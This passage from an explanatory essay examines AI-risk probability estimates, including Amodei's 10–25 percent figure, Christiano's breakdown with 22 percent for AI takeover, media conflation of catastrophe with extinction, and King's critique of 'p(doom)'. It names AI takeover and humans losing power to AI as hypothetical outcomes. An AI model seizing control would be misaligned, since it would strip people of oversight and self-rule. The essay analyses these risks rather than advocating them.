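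If the only account of Amodei's 2025 list is right, he named job loss that year, which the 2023 quotations don't mention. His total still stayed within the earlier range. That range can include a new danger if the combined probability of the others is low enough.

Suppose the older dangers together had a probability x somewhere in the 10–25 percent range, that x hadn't changed by 2025, and that catastrophic job loss is independent of them. Its probability j must then satisfy:

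1 − (1 − x)(1 − j) = 0.25

| Older dangers together (x) | Room left for job loss (j) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 16.7 percent |
| 20 percent | 6.25 percent |
| 25 percent | 0 percent |

Job loss could be the largest part of the 2025 estimate or no part of it. It could also overlap with the older dangers. If mass unemployment is a catastrophe only when it lets a few people take control of the state, Amodei may already have counted some of those futures as seizures of power in his 2023 estimate. Or he may have become less worried about something else between 2023 and 2025, so the two estimates aren't necessarily inconsistent.

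### A number that may not be a sum

These calculations assume that Amodei had a probability for each catastrophe, or at least would have given consistent ones if asked. He may simply have named a number that felt about right. Axios reported in September 2026 that Geoffrey Hinton, who has his own estimate, told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Axios also wrote that month that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

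Amodei's CNN interview suggests something similar, but two transcriptions punctuate it differently, which changes the meaning. In The Tribune's version, he says in one sentence that he used to give unconditional probabilities because they were an easy way to express that there is "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high". On that reading, this is roughly all he meant by the old numbers. NDTV Profit puts a full stop after "express", which makes the rest a separate statement of what he believed in 2026.

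Cooper had asked for the chance that AI kills all humans. In his next remarks, Amodei mentioned "a 10% chance" while explaining why he no longer liked to talk that way. He seems to have meant it as an example of a flat percentage, so it isn't good evidence of his own estimate of extinction.

Amodei said it was more illuminating to break down the probabilities, but he meant by the path the industry takes, not by the kind of catastrophe. Knowing the risk on each path would be useful, though it wouldn't show how much of that risk comes from viruses and how much from dictators.

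### Christiano's 46 percent

Paul Christiano did publish a breakdown by catastrophe, in April 2023. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reprints it with diagrams:

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22 percent | 15 points for systems that humans build, 7 for smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20 percent | 11 points from AI takeover, 9 from other causes such as war or terrorism |
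| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46 percent | 22 points for takeover, 9 for the other deaths, 15 for other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

Takeover and mass death overlap by 11 points, so together they come to 31 percent instead of 42:

22 + 20 − 11 = 31

The 15 points for other failures bring the total to 46 percent. Adding all three headline numbers would give 88 percent, nearly twice Christiano's estimate.

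Christiano's 20 percent covers futures in which more than half of humanity dies, though it is often cited as his estimate of extinction. An event that killed five billion people would count even if about three billion survived. Christiano contributed to the confusion by calling 9 of the 20 percentage points "extinction" in one line of his breakdown, and later admitted that this was imprecise.

By his numbers, most people die within ten years in about 43 percent of the futures that humanity irreversibly damages (20 ÷ 46). If Amodei's 25 percent divided in the same way, the chance of most people dying would be about 11 percent. Amodei may weigh the dangers quite differently, so there is no reason to assume the same split. The example only shows that the probability of mass death can be much lower than a total that also includes dictatorship and other lasting failures.

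Christiano's total also leaves out some terrible futures because they aren't irreversible. A commenter on Young's page imagined one in which an immortal dictator rules everyone for a thousand years and then mellows or loses power. Amodei's 2023 phrase, "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", doesn't require irreversibility, and a thousand years of world dictatorship would surely fit it.

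### How a catastrophe became an extinction

In a June 2025 column, Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity and put Amodei's at 10 to 25 percent. In the next sentence, Axios wrote that the makers of AI saw "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species". It then asked whether readers would get on a plane at those odds.

The definition narrows Amodei's estimate by replacing damage to civilization with human extinction and by requiring that superintelligent AI cause it. This leaves out a terrorist who makes a virus with a model's help and a government that uses obedient AI to rule forever. Amodei had named misuse by people, organizations and nation states in the 2023 interview where he gave his range.

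Other coverage varies in how far it goes:

| Date | Outlet | Number | What the outlet took it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Axios | 10–25 percent | AI "wipes away our species" |
| September 2025 | Axios | 25 percent | AI "destroys humanity" |
| September 2025 | TechRadar | 25 percent | "a society-ending disaster" |
| September 2026 | Axios | 10–25 percent | "a catastrophic outcome" |

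The last reading is the closest to what Amodei said in 2023. Futurism's *AI Caramba* treats Christiano's numbers similarly. It opens with the possible "end of humanity", but quotes him as giving a 10–20 percent chance of an AI takeover with "many [or] most humans dead".

To get from Amodei's total to a probability of extinction, one would need to know both the size of each component and how often each kind of catastrophe kills everyone. Here are two made-up sets of beliefs, with no overlap between components:

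| Component | First person: chance of catastrophe | Share that ends in extinction | Second person: chance of catastrophe | Share that ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risk | 10 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent | 90 percent |
| Misuse for destruction | 5 percent | 10 percent | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Misuse for seizing power | 7 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |
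| Economic disruption | 3 percent | 0 percent | 1 percent | 0 percent |
| Total | 25 percent | | 25 percent | |

Multiplying each chance by its share and adding the results gives a probability of extinction of about 5.6 percent for the first person and 18 percent for the second. Amodei's own probability could be close to either figure, or outside the range between them.

The Axios reading has some basis, since Amodei did answer a question about p(doom) in 2025 and extinction may be a large part of what he fears, but a combined figure can't confirm it. Readers of the plane comparison may also picture everyone on board dying, whereas most of humanity might survive under a world dictatorship. The comparison's basic point would still hold at a much lower number, since no airline could sell tickets for a flight with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

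### Isaac King's case against the term

Isaac King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people who want to reduce the risk should drop the term, mainly because it is ambiguous. P(doom) could mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that people die soon after someone builds superintelligence. Two people may then argue about whether alignment is hard when they actually disagree about whether language models can ever become that capable. King calls the essay speculation, informed by many arguments on Twitter.

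A commenter on the essay gives an example in which Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely take power from humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts that as doom and puts her p(doom) at 90 percent, while Bob counts only deaths and puts his at 5 percent. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humanity will almost certainly stay in charge, although they expect the same outcome. Another commenter asked about dangers that don't come from AI, and King agreed that a person might report a high p(doom) because of bioterrorism and others might assume they meant AI.

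King also thinks p(doom) is a poor way to persuade people. Most people aren't used to putting probabilities on events that have never happened, and they also find the idea that AI could kill them strange, so they tend to reject both together. Campaigners convinced the public that climate change and nuclear war were dangerous without centering their argument on a percentage. Among people who worry about AI, a high p(doom) can become a way to show they belong, which gives them a reason to exaggerate it.

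The complaint about ambiguity applies almost exactly to Amodei's numbers, since he set no deadline in the quoted answers and never said how bad "really, really badly" was. King advises naming the precise event when talking to someone who understands probability, and using ordinary words such as "it's risky" with everyone else.

### What a rough number is good for

Ordinary words leave room for an even wider range of views than the totals do. Someone who calls AI risky might put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or at 60 percent. When Amodei wrote in January 2026 of "a real risk with a measurable probability", readers learned less about his view than they had from "25 percent", despite that number's problems.

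One commenter objected to King's advice because critics often reply that every technology is risky and people are still alive, and the commenter couldn't see how to answer that without talking about probabilities. King accepted that it is fair to discuss probabilities once the other side has raised the subject.

Another commenter argued that such estimates are nearly worthless because they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. People usually apply such an error to the odds, so that the probability can't pass 100 percent. A probability of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3. Ten times lower is 1 to 30, or about 3 percent, and ten times higher is 10 to 3, or about 77 percent. That range is very wide, but it excludes LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent and Yampolskiy's of more than 99 percent. A government would have good reason to act differently depending on which of the three estimates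 it believed.

Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next. The numbers were still precise enough to question. When a reader asked how much his estimate depended on efforts to prevent a takeover, he said that without any such effort, the chance of human-built systems taking over would be more like 50 percent than 15.

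An interviewer could do the same with Amodei by asking how likely AI is to kill most people by 2050, and how much of that risk comes from deliberate attacks. He might decline, as he did in 2023 when Patel asked him to divide up his probabilities. But readers would learn more about the components from even a rough answer to either question than from another total.
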